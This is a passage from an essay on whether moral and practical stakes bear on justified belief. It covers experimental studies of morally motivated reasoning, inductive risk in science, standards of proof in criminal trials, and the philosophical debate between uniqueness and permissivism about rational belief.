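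Moral considerations could affect these answers in two ways. First, they could change how much evidence is enough, so that Adam needs less evidence than a stranger would to think well of John. Participants allowed Adam to be up to 67% confident of John's innocence, but the machine only 58%. Across the six stories, they didn't give people similar freedom to be more pessimistic than the machine, so they weren't just making allowances for human imprecision. Second, moral considerations could justify a belief independently of the evidence. The 17% of participants who went beyond the evidence seem to have had this in mind, since they recommended beliefs that they themselves said the evidence didn't support.

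Even the first of these is more than a shift in threshold. A lower threshold would let Adam accept that John is innocent at a credence of, say, 0.39, but it wouldn't raise that credence. Many participants, who answered on a scale of probabilities, raised the probability itself.

### The groom's odds

In another experiment, a 19-year-old called Brian has just married Maya when he reads that 70% of couples like them divorce within five years. He talks it over with his friend Patrick until they both have the same relevant information. Brian feels that his vows oblige him to be optimistic. Patrick has no such obligation, but he dislikes the thought of anyone getting divorced.

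Cusimano and Lombrozo excluded participants who thought Brian's and Patrick's evidence pointed to noticeably different chances of divorce. The 142 who remained put the chance at a little under 60% for both men. Half then read that each man had come to believe the chance was 70%, and the other half read that each had come to believe it was zero. The participants rated these beliefs from 1 to 7.

| | Brian | Patrick |
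|---|---|---|
| Enough evidence for a 70% chance of divorce | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Enough evidence for no chance of divorce | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Justified in believing there is a 70% chance | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Justified in believing there is no chance | 5.2 | 4.7 |

The participants thought Brian had better evidence for a belief almost 60 points from their own estimate than for one about 10 points away. This is hard to defend as a judgement about evidence. Patrick's ratings are almost as strange, because he had made no vows and yet participants rated his evidence no lower when he ruled out divorce. Perhaps some participants didn't take "there is no chance" as a forecast. A newlywed who says it may be expressing commitment, just as Jack predicts his party's victory out of loyalty.

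People don't think moral considerations generally override evidence. In a larger experiment with four of the stories, 1,021 participants rated beliefs that followed the evidence as more justified on average (5.2) than optimistic ones (4.7). People may also recommend optimism only when it is harmless. In a study by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, participants thought someone deciding whether to start a business should be realistic about its chances, but someone who had already started one should be optimistic.

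Most of the stories also concern what people owe to friends, spouses or pupils. Cusimano and Lombrozo suggest that if John's accuser said he had sexually assaulted her, people might no longer want Adam to give John the benefit of the doubt, because Adam would owe her something too.

### People who know they are biased

People also seem to accept this kind of reasoning in themselves. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, asked 347 people about claims such as that God exists or that genetically modified food is safe. When participants thought their evidence didn't favour a claim, they believed it only 17% of the time, but this rose to 43% for the fifth of claims they considered most morally valuable to believe. They mostly felt justified in believing these claims.

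In another of their experiments, 800 participants first said how much they worried about teenagers with gender dysphoria who get treatment and regret it, and about those who need treatment and never get it. This measured how bad they thought each kind of mistake would be. Each participant then read about one of two results from a Dutch study of 70 such teenagers who took drugs that suppress puberty. After two years, the teenagers' psychological functioning had improved, but their dysphoria had not. The study had no control group, so neither result shows what the drugs did.

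Among people who had made the same initial guess about the treatment, those who worried more about regret were less likely than those with the opposite worry to accept that functioning had improved, and more likely to accept that dysphoria had not improved. They also tended to say that this worry had influenced them. About three quarters of participants thought each worry had influenced them by the right amount.

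One would expect this if people were following the formula for thresholds. Two readers could agree about the evidence, as Ann and Cara did about the reading programme, and one could still withhold belief because she thought a mistake would be worse than the other reader did.

The experiment can't rule out other influences, because people's worries were correlated with their initial guesses (0.49), and a single question about those guesses may have missed some of what they already believed. The results did hold among participants who reported no experience of the subject. Cusimano and Lombrozo don't claim that people always notice when morality influences their beliefs, and they take no position on whether it should. Norms that let morality influence belief probably make people less accurate, since Cusimano and Lombrozo report elsewhere that people who think one should take account of opposing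 evidence make more accurate predictions about basketball games and world events.

### Rudner, Jeffrey and Douglas

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that even scientists have to make value judgements as part of their work. No amount of evidence proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question. We should be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of some ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

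Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do about it. One hypothesis can bear on many decisions, and no single threshold suits all of them. For example, a doctor injecting children needs to be surer that a vaccine contains no live virus than a vet injecting mice. A scientist who announces that she accepts the hypothesis has chosen a threshold for both without knowing what either has at stake.

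Rudner had anticipated this reply. He thought that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has thereby accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9. Jeffrey denied this, and he seems to have been right. A woman can be 90% sure that she locked the door without accepting any hypothesis about probabilities.

Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument in 2000 by pointing out that scientists must make choices long before they have a probability to report. One of her examples is a 1978 study in which researchers fed rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and looked for tumours in their livers. When other pathologists later examined the same slides, they counted different numbers of tumours because some slides were hard to classify.

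Suppose a study compares 50 rats exposed to dioxin with 50 unexposed rats. Of the exposed rats, 9 have clear tumours and 8 are borderline. Of the unexposed rats, 4 have clear tumours and 2 are borderline. If the pathologist counts every borderline case as a tumour, the totals are 17 and 6, a difference that would arise by chance only about 1 or 2% of the time. If the pathologist counts none of them, the totals are 9 and 4, a difference that chance could easily produce. Anyone who later calculates the probability that dioxin causes cancer will start from one of these pairs of numbers. Douglas thinks the pathologist should therefore consider whether it would be worse to miss a real danger or to raise a false alarm.

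Jeffrey could say that the pathologist should give each borderline slide a probability too. Sometimes she can, and doing so would hide fewer value judgements in the final figures. But she also has to decide which slides are too damaged to use, whether the stain worked and when to stop looking, and nobody can report a probability for every one of these decisions. Even if Jeffrey is right about what an ideal report would contain, Douglas's account of how scientists have to work is probably correct.

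Douglas also limits the role of values. They may help settle whether the evidence is sufficient, which she calls an indirect role, but they may not replace evidence, which would be a direct role. A pathologist may count a borderline slide as a tumour because missing a carcinogen would be worse than a false alarm, but she may not count a healthy liver as diseased because she wants the government to ban dioxin. This rule would let Adam ask for more proof before concluding that John is guilty, but it wouldn't let him treat his loyalty as a sign that John is innocent. Douglas was writing about science, though, and some philosophers think that friends have obligations to each other that scientists don't have to the animals they study.

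### The mushroom

Pragmatic encroachment is the view that practical stakes affect whether a belief is justified, even outside science. Ross illustrates it with someone who sees a wild mushroom on a country walk. Does she need stronger evidence to believe it is safe if she plans to eat it than if she is just walking past?

Suppose she is 99% sure that it is safe. A pleasant meal is worth 1 to her, and poisoning would cost her 1,000. The expected value of eating the mushroom is

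0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01

so she shouldn't eat it unless she is more than 99.9% sure. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath have argued from cases like this to encroachment. If someone is justified in believing something, they say, she can rely on it when she decides what to do. So if the walker were justified in believing that the mushroom is safe, she could reason "it's safe, so I'll eat it". This would be terrible reasoning at 99%, so she isn't justified in believing it. But if she were just walking past, the same evidence would be enough.

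The strongest objection is that stakes affect what we should do, not what we should believe. The calculation already explains why she shouldn't eat the mushroom, even though her credence stays at 0.99. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensic science, makes the same distinction. Its author would treat a defendant accused of a crime of passion differently from a suspected serial killer even if he were 99% confident of guilt in both cases. According to Cusimano and Lombrozo, many scholars similarly hold that values may affect how much evidence we demand before distributing a vaccine, but not whether scientists believe it is safe.

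Jeffrey's point about the doctor and the vet strengthens the objection. Suppose the walker photographs the mushroom and writes "edible" under the picture, and then her companion offers to cook it. She has learned nothing new about mushrooms, but encroachment implies that she was justified in believing it was safe when she wrote the caption and stopped being justified when he offered to cook it. It also implies that she could regain her justification by caring less about being poisoned.

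Defenders of encroachment can reply that people don't constantly calculate expected values. Believing something partly means treating it as settled and no longer thinking about the alternatives, and it makes sense to settle a question sooner when less depends on it. Cusimano and Lombrozo describe a driver who can't remember whether she left her car windows down. If the car is empty, she can assume she did, because she usually does, but if a child is inside, she should go back and check.

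That is good advice, but people who think stakes affect only how we should act can accept it, because checking is an action. Neither side has to say that a child in the car makes it less likely that the windows are down. Both can also agree that the walker should be 99% sure the mushroom is safe and should still leave it where it is. They still disagree about whether to call her belief justified, and the answer depends largely on whether "belief" means a high credence or treating something as settled.

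### A stranger at the club

The dispute matters more if a belief can itself do harm. In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin hosted a dinner at his Washington club to celebrate the Presidential Medal of Freedom he would receive the next day. A white woman handed him a cloakroom ticket and told him to fetch her coat. Franklin was Black, and most of the Black men in the building probably worked there. Moral encroachment is the view that the moral stakes of a belief affect whether it is justified. On this view, the woman might have needed stronger evidence to believe that Franklin was an attendant than to believe something equally probable but harmless.

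By Franklin's account, however, all the attendants wore uniforms and he did not. Suppose that nine out of ten Black men in the club were staff, and that only 1% of staff were ever out of uniform. The odds that a Black man without a uniform was staff would be 9 × 0.01, or 0.09 to 1, a probability of about 8%. The woman's belief therefore failed the ordinary standard of evidence, and we don't need a stricter moral standard to explain her mistake. Georgi Gardiner has argued that many objectionable beliefs about race rest on a similar misreading of the evidence.

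A test of moral encroachment needs a case where the statistic is someone's only evidence. Suppose nobody at the club wears a uniform, so a guest's credence that a stranger works there should be 0.9. On one version of moral encroachment, this isn't enough for belief, because a mistake would insult him and the same people suffer this mistake repeatedly. If this makes a false belief 20 times as bad as a true one is good, the threshold is about 0.95, so she shouldn't believe that he works there. The threshold can be lower for other beliefs, so she could still believe that the soup contains cream with a credence of 0.9.

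Rima Basu claims, more radically, that a belief about someone can wrong him even if the evidence supports it. If a true belief could also wrong him, r in the formula would have to fall as well. Once r reaches 0, no credence below certainty is high enough, because the belief does harm if false and no good if true. But this can't be right for every belief that a Black man works at the club, since there is nothing wrong with believing it of the head waiter who has just introduced himself. A defender of Basu has to say that the wrong lies in inferring from a man's race that he works there. That would be a requirement about the kind of evidence, like the one that makes jurors reluctant to rely on the Blue Bus Company's share of the buses.

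People's ordinary opinions support this requirement in some cases but not others. The participants who judged the six stories thought people should be more optimistic about a Black stranger than the figures suggested, but did not think people should be quicker to assume that a woman is a surgeon. Jack Cao and colleagues found that people who judge a surgeon more likely to be a man condemn others for making the same judgement. They may apply a stricter rule to others or assume that others reached the conclusion through prejudice.

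People seem to demand more proof of a disrespectful conclusion. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023) had 700 people read about one of two similar real studies of restaurant customers in Houston. When the study found that Black customers tipped less than white ones, 53% of readers accepted the result, compared with 70% when it found no difference. Prior beliefs don't easily explain this, because readers had guessed beforehand, on average, that Black customers tipped slightly less. Readers who didn't accept the finding of lower tips were more likely than those who did to say that a concern for respect had influenced them.

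The guest at the club could take her ticket to the cloakroom and avoid insulting anyone without changing what she believes. That doesn't answer Basu, who thinks holding the belief can itself wrong someone. But there is a strong reason not to let moral considerations lower her credence. If she persuaded herself that only half of the Black men in the building were staff, she would be mistaken about the club and would think its membership fairer than it was.

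### Does murder need stronger proof than theft?

A criminal conviction is an action, so even someone who thinks that stakes never bear on belief can let them affect how sure a court should be. This idea is old. In *Recherches sur la probabilité des jugements* (English translation 2019), the French mathematician Poisson credits Laplace with the view that the probability needed for a conviction depends on weighing the danger of acquitting a guilty person against that of convicting an innocent one. These dangers vary from crime to crime, but the legal standard mostly stays the same. Ross points out that the International Criminal Court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt for war crimes, just as a local court does for petty theft.

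The threshold of proof for a conviction is w/(r + w), where w is the harm of convicting an innocent person and r is the harm of acquitting a guilty one. Because it depends only on how these harms compare, a graver charge does not require stronger proof unless it raises w relative to r. A wrongful conviction for murder is far worse than one for theft, which may seem a reason to demand stronger proof, but a wrongful acquittal is also far worse. The figures in this table are invented.

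| Charge | w | r | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petty theft, with a fine | 10 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Murder, with a long sentence | 500 | 50 | 0.91 |
| Murder, with the death penalty | 1,000 | 50 | 0.95 |
| Murder, by someone likely to kill again | 500 | 250 | 0.67 |

If both harms are 50 times as great, the threshold stays the same. This also makes sense of a civil rule that Ross mentions, under which a court uses the balance of probabilities to decide both whether a hedge is overgrown and whether to take a child from a home that may be dangerous. Removing a safe child and leaving a child in danger are both terrible mistakes, but if they are about equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, as it is for the hedge.

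The last row of the table is harder to accept, because under it a court could convict someone of murder on weaker evidence than it would need for shoplifting. Larry Laudan defended something close to this. He argued that Americans are more likely to become victims of a violent criminal the system has released than to be wrongly convicted, and at one point he suggested a standard of about 65%. That standard would be right if convicting an innocent person were a little less than twice as bad as acquitting a guilty one. Critics have attacked his statistics, but Ross also objects to his reasoning, because if crime became bad enough, the same argument would justify imprisoning people on reasonable suspicion.

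The last row also leaves out part of the harm of a wrongful conviction. When a court convicts the wrong person of a murder, the police stop looking for the killer. Suppose that freeing the killer adds 200 to r, and that the police would have had an even chance of catching him if they had kept looking. Then convicting the wrong man adds 100 to w, and the threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.71, which is still well below the threshold for theft.

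Ross's own solution is to let harsher punishment raise the standard of proof but not to let the danger of releasing the guilty lower it. A conviction permits the community to blame and punish someone, while an acquittal means only that the evidence wasn't strong enough for that and guarantees nothing about what the defendant will do next. To support the first claim, he compares a country that cuts off a thief's hand with one that fines him, and judges that the country with the harsher penalty should require stronger proof. The formula gives the same result, because the harsher punishment raises w while the harm of letting a thief go free stays roughly the same.

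The second half can't be entirely right. If the harm of acquitting the guilty counted for nothing, r would be 0 and the threshold would be 1, so no court could convict. Ross accepts that the system must have a reasonable prospect of convicting people. But if r stayed at 1 for murder, as it is for theft in the table, while w rose to 500, courts would need to be 99.8% sure, and few murderers would go to prison. So r has to rise at least somewhat with the seriousness of the crime. Ross may still be right that a court shouldn't count a prediction about what this defendant will do if freed, since an innocent defendant may fit the same profile.

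Some apparent differences in standards are differences in priors. The eighteenth-century jurist Cesare Beccaria thought we should be harder to convince of serious crimes because fewer people commit them. A juror who follows him is like Ben, who needed more evidence than Ann to reach the same threshold. Beccaria's premise isn't always true, since sexual assault is serious but not especially rare. The old rule for treason, which the U.S. Constitution preserves, does set a special standard, but it does so by requiring a particular kind of evidence for conviction, normally the testimony of two witnesses.

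Letting the standard vary with the punishment would also cause practical problems. *On Rational Jurisprudence* (2022) notes that the judge often chooses the sentence after the verdict and has wide discretion. Jurors may therefore not know how much harm a wrongful conviction would do. They may adjust their standards anyway. Conviction rates in England rose after the country stopped transporting convicts overseas and abolished the death penalty for many crimes. Perhaps jurors needed less proof once the punishments were milder, though Ross notes that earlier juries may instead have refused to convict people they believed were guilty.

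Courts could avoid some of this guesswork by giving jurors a number for each crime, but they have resisted giving any number. In *McCullough v. State* (1983), which *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) describes, a Nevada trial judge told jurors that reasonable doubt was about seven and a half on a scale of ten. The state's Supreme Court reversed the decision, calling reasonable doubt "inherently qualitative". *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) argues that choosing the number is a problem for institutions, not a defect in reasoning about proof with probabilities. Without a number, jurors can ask for more proof of murder than of petty theft, as the jurors in Illinois said they would. But two juries can also reach different verdicts on the same charge and evidence only because one is more afraid of convicting an innocent person.

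## Can two people with the same evidence rationally believe different things?

Jurors who weigh mistakes differently can rationally vote differently on the same evidence, but it is harder to say whether they can also rationally hold different beliefs. Uniqueness is the thesis that a body of evidence permits only one rational attitude to a claim. If it is true, two jurors who have the same evidence and disagree about the defendant's guilt can't both be rational. Permissivism is the denial of uniqueness. Permissivists think that some bodies of evidence, but not all, permit more than one rational attitude. For example, they don't think people can rationally differ about how likely a fair coin is to land heads.

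The philosopher Gideon Rosen found it obvious that reasonable people with the same evidence can disagree. He pointed out that palaeontologists disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and that thoughtful people can go on disagreeing after carefully reviewing the evidence. Examples like this prove less than they seem to, for two reasons. Smith (2023), in *Permissivism*, reports Nathan Ballantyne's suggestion that we may be judging the people and not their beliefs, since someone who is generally reasonable can still get a particular question wrong. Alvin Goldman added that two people rarely have all the same evidence. Ben doubted the reading programme more than Ann did, but if he had watched a dozen programmes fail, he had evidence she lacked, so a defender of uniqueness can call them both rational.

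Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, doubts that hidden differences in evidence explain every case. If any experience could count as evidence about dinosaurs, she says, we couldn't say that a palaeontologist has more evidence about them than a philosopher who has shopped at more grocery stores in Ohio. She is right that shopping isn't evidence about dinosaurs, but two palaeontologists who have read the same papers may still have different evidence because they have handled different fossils.

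A better argument for permissivism is that uniqueness requires extraordinary precision. Schoenfield asks how confident she should be that there are more than 300 elephants. If uniqueness applies to credences, exactly one number is right, to every decimal place, and no known principle of reasoning would produce it. If it applies to beliefs, some exact number of observed black ravens, perhaps 28, must be just enough to justify believing that all ravens are black.

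One could reply that the evidence supports a precise credence, say 0.7, but that someone who arrives at 0.68 is close enough to be rational. Titelbaum and Kopec, in *When Rational Reasoners Reason Differently*, point out that this reply gives up uniqueness about people but keeps it about evidence. They go further, and think that evidence usually supports a claim only relative to a method of reasoning, and that more than one method is rational.

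Permissivists also disagree about whether a single person ever has a choice. If each person has one way of weighing evidence, and it always yields one answer, two people may rationally differ even though neither had another rational option. This view is called interpersonal permissivism. Intrapersonal permissivism holds that the same person could rationally take any of several attitudes on the same evidence. Smith describes an example of Kopec's, in which a scientist with a reliable mind-reading device will put a cat in a box only if you come to believe within five minutes that he will. Whichever belief you form will be true, so it is hard to call either one irrational, although some would say you should suspend judgement. However, few beliefs make themselves true. A juror's belief that a defendant is guilty, for example, does not.

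### Clifford and James

Many permissivists turn to an old debate about faith for a more ordinary source of variation. In 1877 the mathematician W. K. Clifford wrote that it is always wrong, for everyone, "to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". His best-known example is a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship and lets it sail. Clifford thought the man would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

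William James replied to Clifford in "The Will to Believe" (1896) that we have two aims, to believe truth and to avoid error, and that these aims conflict. Someone who believes nothing will make no mistakes but will never learn anything, so suspending judgement also carries a risk, that of missing a truth. James wrote that "worse things than being duped may happen to a man in this world", and thought Clifford had simply put the fear of error first.

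Clifford's principle doesn't specify how much evidence is sufficient. James's two aims, believing truths and avoiding errors, can be used to set a threshold. A person's threshold is w/(r + w), where r is how much she cares about believing truths and w is how much she cares about avoiding errors. In *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality*, Schwarz gives the example of a claim that the evidence supports to degree 0.8.

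| | Value of a true belief | Cost of a false belief | Expected value of believing | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1 | 1 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.5 | Believes |
| Second person | 1 | 10 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 | 0.91 | Doesn't believe |

The costs here are the costs of being wrong as such. They don't include the practical or moral harm that might follow.

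Some ways of weighing true beliefs against false ones lead to contradiction. Suppose a true belief is worth 2 to someone and a false one loses her only 1, so that her threshold for belief is a probability of 1/3. If the evidence about God is evenly balanced, believing that God exists has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1, or 0.5, so she should believe it. By the same arithmetic, she should also believe that God doesn't exist. Exactly one of the two beliefs is true, so she gains 2 and loses 1 by holding both. *Jamesian epistemology formalised* shows that the formula excludes such pairs of beliefs only for someone who counts an error as worse than a truth is good, with equal weights as the borderline case. But then her threshold is above 0.5, and she loses the right to believe when the evidence is evenly balanced, which is roughly what James was trying to defend.

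The two people in the table disagree very little, since both think the claim is 80% likely, just as Ann and Cara both thought the reading programme was 89% likely to work. Someone could accept this much variation in belief and still insist that the evidence permits only one credence. Schwarz also wonders what it means to care ten times as much about error as about truth. He can understand the numbers only as a summary of how readily someone forms beliefs. If he is right, Cara's weights describe her caution but can't justify it.

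### White's pills

Roger White began the current debate with a 2005 paper in defence of uniqueness. In his best-known argument, he compares reasoning with taking a pill. Suppose you have no evidence about whether a defendant is guilty, and someone offers you two pills, one that would make you believe he is guilty and one that would make you believe he is innocent. You take one at random and come to believe he is guilty. If you remember how you came to believe it, you should stop believing it, because the pill you picked has nothing to do with what he did.

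Now suppose you have sat through a trial, and a permissivist tells you that the evidence permits either belief. White's argument continues as follows:

1. Careful reasoning from this evidence could rationally lead you to believe that the defendant is guilty or to believe that he is innocent.
2. So the evidence doesn't determine which belief you end up with, and something else must, such as your temperament or upbringing.
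3. Your upbringing has no more to do with his guilt than the pill did.
4. So you are no more likely to reach the truth by reasoning than by taking a pill.
5. That is absurd, so the evidence can't permit both beliefs.

A permissivist might answer that reasoning isn't random, because each person follows her own standards for weighing evidence. White's second case is about where those standards come from. A student learned one set of standards at MIT and would have learned the opposite set at Berkeley. If both sets are rational, and she went to MIT because of a scholarship, then the scholarship determined her later beliefs as arbitrarily as the pill would have.

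Schoenfield discusses a student who is undecided about a philosophical question and has applied to Oxford and Harvard. She knows that she would hear the same arguments at either university, but that she would rationally reach a firm view at one and the opposite view at the other. Normally, if you know what you will rationally believe once you are better informed, you should believe it now. But here that would mean a letter of admission could settle the question for her before she had attended any lectures, which seems strange.

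### Trusting one's own standards

Schoenfield replies that a person can trust her own standards while granting that other people's are rational. As Schoenfield uses the term, having standards partly means thinking that they tend to lead to the truth. Her example is Sally, an atheist who finds the existence of evil a powerful argument against God. Sally knows that a rational person could weigh the arguments differently and believe in God, but she thinks her own way of weighing them is more likely to get the answer right. So she has a reason to refuse White's pill, which might give her a belief that conflicts with her standards or replace those standards with others she now trusts less.

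The undecided student can make a similar reply. She needn't adopt her future self's belief, because she defers only to better-informed people who weigh evidence as she does, and her future self will have different standards. Once she has the new standards, though, she will trust them. Schoenfield admits that it sounds peculiar to advise people to refuse the pill but not to worry if they discover they have already taken it.

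She is less confident about this advice for students than for people who grew up in a religious community. Standards that someone picks up at university may conflict with others they already hold, which would make their new beliefs irrational, whereas standards from childhood have probably shaped the rest of their thinking. This may be true, but it has the uncomfortable consequence that the earlier and more thoroughly a community shapes someone's mind, the less reason they have to worry about that influence.

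Sally can't give a reason to trust her standards that doesn't rely on those same standards. Schoenfield accepts this and says defenders of uniqueness are no better off, which seems right. But a defender of uniqueness who disagrees with a believer thinks one of them has made a mistake in reasoning. Sally thinks her religious friend has reasoned rationally from the same evidence and is still less likely than she is to be right. David Christensen found her view odd, because it implies she has some way of reaching the truth other than responding rationally to her evidence.

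Schoenfield's reply shows that Sally isn't incoherent and explains why her belief doesn't feel arbitrary to her, but it doesn't remove the arbitrariness. Simpson (2017), in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, argues that it only moves the problem from beliefs to standards. Sally's friend can say everything Sally says, and they can't both be right about whose standards are the better guide. Henry Coppée, who taught the gambler's fallacy in his textbook, presumably trusted his standards too. If Sally can only judge her standards by using them, she will approve of them however bad they are.

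Simpson thinks a person's cognitive abilities can supply the missing reason. One doctor might be good with statistics, and another at noticing small changes in a patient. Each could sensibly rely on the method she uses well, without thinking it is better in general. This reason is more convincing than an acceptance letter, and other people can check it. It also allows for far fewer rational disagreements, since Sally and her friend may be equally good at every kind of reasoning that bears on whether God exists.

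Schoenfield (2023) returns to the student example with a different argument in *Meditations on Beliefs Formed Arbitrarily*. She imagines choosing between Columbia and Arizona to study neuroscience, knowing that one department will lead her to accept a theory about smell and the other will lead her to reject it. She asks whether someone who cares only about accuracy should mind.

Suppose she starts with a credence of exactly 0.5, and each department would move her to 0.8 or 0.2 regardless of the truth. The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, is the squared distance between a credence and the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If she stays at 0.5, her inaccuracy is 0.25 either way. If she goes to graduate school, it is equally likely to be 0.04 or 0.64, which averages 0.34, so she should try to keep her credence at 0.5.

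But people who say they have no idea rarely have a credence of exactly 0.5. If they did, the smallest piece of evidence would make them favor one side. Schoenfield finds no accuracy-based argument that a person with no definite credence should stay that way, and she ends up much less averse to letting the department decide. That seems fair, but even if she has no reason to resist the department's influence, that influence may not give her a reason to think the other department is wrong.

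### Ten people in a room

White's argument depends on the assumption that if two opposite beliefs are both rational, someone who reasons her way to one of them has only an even chance of being right. Titelbaum and Kopec deny this. If a bin contains at least one red jellybean and one green one, they say, it doesn't follow that half the jellybeans are red.

Titelbaum and Kopec illustrate this with a case they call the Reasoning Room, in which ten people have the same evidence but use ten different methods of reasoning about it. For each hypothesis they are given, nine people reach the same correct conclusion and one reaches the opposite. The person who is wrong changes unpredictably, so over time each person is right 90% of the time. Titelbaum and Kopec think each person may rationally believe what her own reasoning supports, even though she knows that someone in the room rationally believes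 the opposite. Her reasoning gives her a 90% chance of being right, while White's pill would give her a 50% chance.

On this view, it doesn't matter that she got her method by accident, because nearly any method in the room would have worked well on nearly any question. White himself learned that David Hume was born in 1711 by opening a book at random, and he saw nothing wrong with finding evidence by luck. Titelbaum and Kopec think we can get our methods by luck in the same way, provided that most of the available methods are reliable.

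Two people in the room should change their credences when they compare results. Suppose you have a credence of 0.9 in a hypothesis, then ask someone at random and learn that she rejects it. If you are right, only one of the other nine people disagrees with you, so the chance of picking someone who disagrees was 1/9. If you are wrong, all nine disagree, so the chance was 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/9, which turns your odds of 9 to 1 into even odds, a credence of 0.5. If she had agreed with you, you could have been certain, because nobody would agree with you if you were wrong.

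Smith argues that permissivists contradict themselves in a case of this kind, because they have to say both that you may keep your belief and that you should suspend judgement. But these claims seem to apply at different times. You may keep your belief before you ask, and should suspend judgement afterwards, when you have learned something new.

A defender of uniqueness has a better reply, which is that the ten people never had the same evidence. Each knows what her own reasoning led her to conclude, and nobody else does until she tells them. Titelbaum and Kopec object that someone could then create evidence for a hypothesis merely by misjudging the evidence she already had. That would be strange in general, but it isn't so strange in this room. A stranger outside who heard what one of the ten had concluded should be 90% confident that it was true, and it would be odd if her conclusion were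 evidence for him but not for her.

Either way, the example shows how two people can rationally differ before they compare notes. It doesn't support the kind of permissivism people most often want, which would let two jurors rationally disagree even after telling each other everything. Two people from the Reasoning Room who shared everything would both have a confidence of 0.5.

The room also helps test another argument for uniqueness. Sinan Dogramaci and Sophie Horowitz argue that we call each other irrational to encourage everyone to follow the same reliable rules. If you and I reason by the same rules, I can rely on your conclusions as if I had looked at the evidence myself. They think this works best if only one set of rules is rational. But if the ten people all used the same method, with the same 90% success rate, they would all be wrong together a tenth of the time, and asking around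 would never reveal it. With ten different methods, anyone who polls the room will always get the right answer.

### Attitudes to risk and priors

James's two aims explain how people who agree about the probability of a claim can differ about whether to believe it. Richard Pettigrew's book *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2022) extends the idea to the probabilities themselves. This isn't straightforward, because philosophers usually require any measure of accuracy to give the lowest expected penalty to the credence that matches the evidence. For example, if the evidence supports a claim to degree 0.8, the expected Brier penalty is 0.25 for a credence of 0.5, 0.17 for 0.9 and 0.16 for 0.8, which is the lowest possible. On any such measure, a person who wants to be accurate should match her credence to the evidence.

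Pettigrew therefore applies attitudes to risk earlier, when a person has no evidence and is choosing a prior. Without probabilities, the person cannot yet calculate an expected penalty, so they list the possible outcomes of each prior from best to worst and give each place on the list a weight. A cautious person gives more weight to the bad outcomes and a bold person gives more to the good ones.

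For a single claim, a prior of 0.7 has a Brier penalty of 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.49 if it is false, while a prior of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25 either way. Suppose Hugo gives the best case a weight of 0.7 and the worst case 0.3. His weighted penalty for a prior of 0.7 is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21, which is lower than 0.25, so he prefers 0.7. Gina reverses the weights and gets 0.37, so she prefers 0.5. The last column of the table shows their credences after evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8, like the trial of the reading programme.

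| | Weight on the best case | Prior | Credence after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gina | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| Hugo | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Iris | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.77 |

Hugo and Iris have the same attitude to risk, but one began by leaning towards the claim and the other by leaning against it. Both priors score 0.21, and the rule favours neither. Pettigrew's theory therefore permits either prior for the same person, as well as different priors for different people, which raises the question of why Hugo shouldn't switch to Iris's whenever he likes. In a review of Pettigrew's book *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, Babic (2025) says Pettigrew's answer is that a person who abandons her prior is starting from scratch, which is neither rational nor irrational. Babic finds it hard to distinguish this from an ordinary change of mind without evidence, and so do I.

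Babic also doubts that anyone could use the theory, because we don't choose our beliefs the way we choose our actions. He would rather use risk to describe credences than to select them. A credence of 0.9 is risky because its penalty will be either 0.01 or 0.81, while a credence of 0.5 carries no such risk because its penalty is 0.25 either way. On his approach, we could call Hugo's prior riskier than Gina's, but that wouldn't show that either is reasonable.

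### Seventeen green birds

Schwarz thinks the biggest flaw in Pettigrew's theory is that it allows priors that nobody could learn from. If the first 17 birds you see on a remote island are green, you should be fairly confident that the next one will be green too.

A cautious person in Pettigrew's theory has to give every possibility the same prior. Suppose that birds are either green or blue, so that there are 2^18, or 262,144, possible sequences of 18 birds. After she sees 17 green birds, only two sequences are left, one ending in green and one in blue. They were equally likely at the start and still are, so her credence that the next bird is green is 0.5, just as it was before she saw any birds.

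A bold person can do better, but only by luck. She may give a high prior to the sequence in which all 18 birds are green. But the theory lets her swap the priors of any two sequences, so she may instead give that high prior to the sequence of 17 green birds followed by a blue one. Each green bird she saw would then make her more confident that the eighteenth would be blue.

Pettigrew considers adding a requirement that priors respect known chances. For example, if you know that a quarter of the balls in an urn are green, your credence in drawing a green one should be 1/4. Schwarz replies that this doesn't help on the island, where nobody knows the chances. As Babic notes, Pettigrew also points out that his theory permits priors that are bad for learning but doesn't require them. That doesn't answer the complaint that the theory permits too much. The theory also does require such a prior of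 a cautious person, because the even prior is the only one it allows her.

The same freedom means that conspiracy theorists can count as rational. Suppose a man starts with odds of 999 to 1 that the moon landings were faked, then meets evidence that is 100 times as likely if they were real. His odds fall to about 10 to 1, so he is still about 91% confident that the landings were faked, and he has made no mistake in updating. Pettigrew answers that what the man does with such a belief may be objectionable. Babic wanted to hear more about what is wrong with the belief itself.

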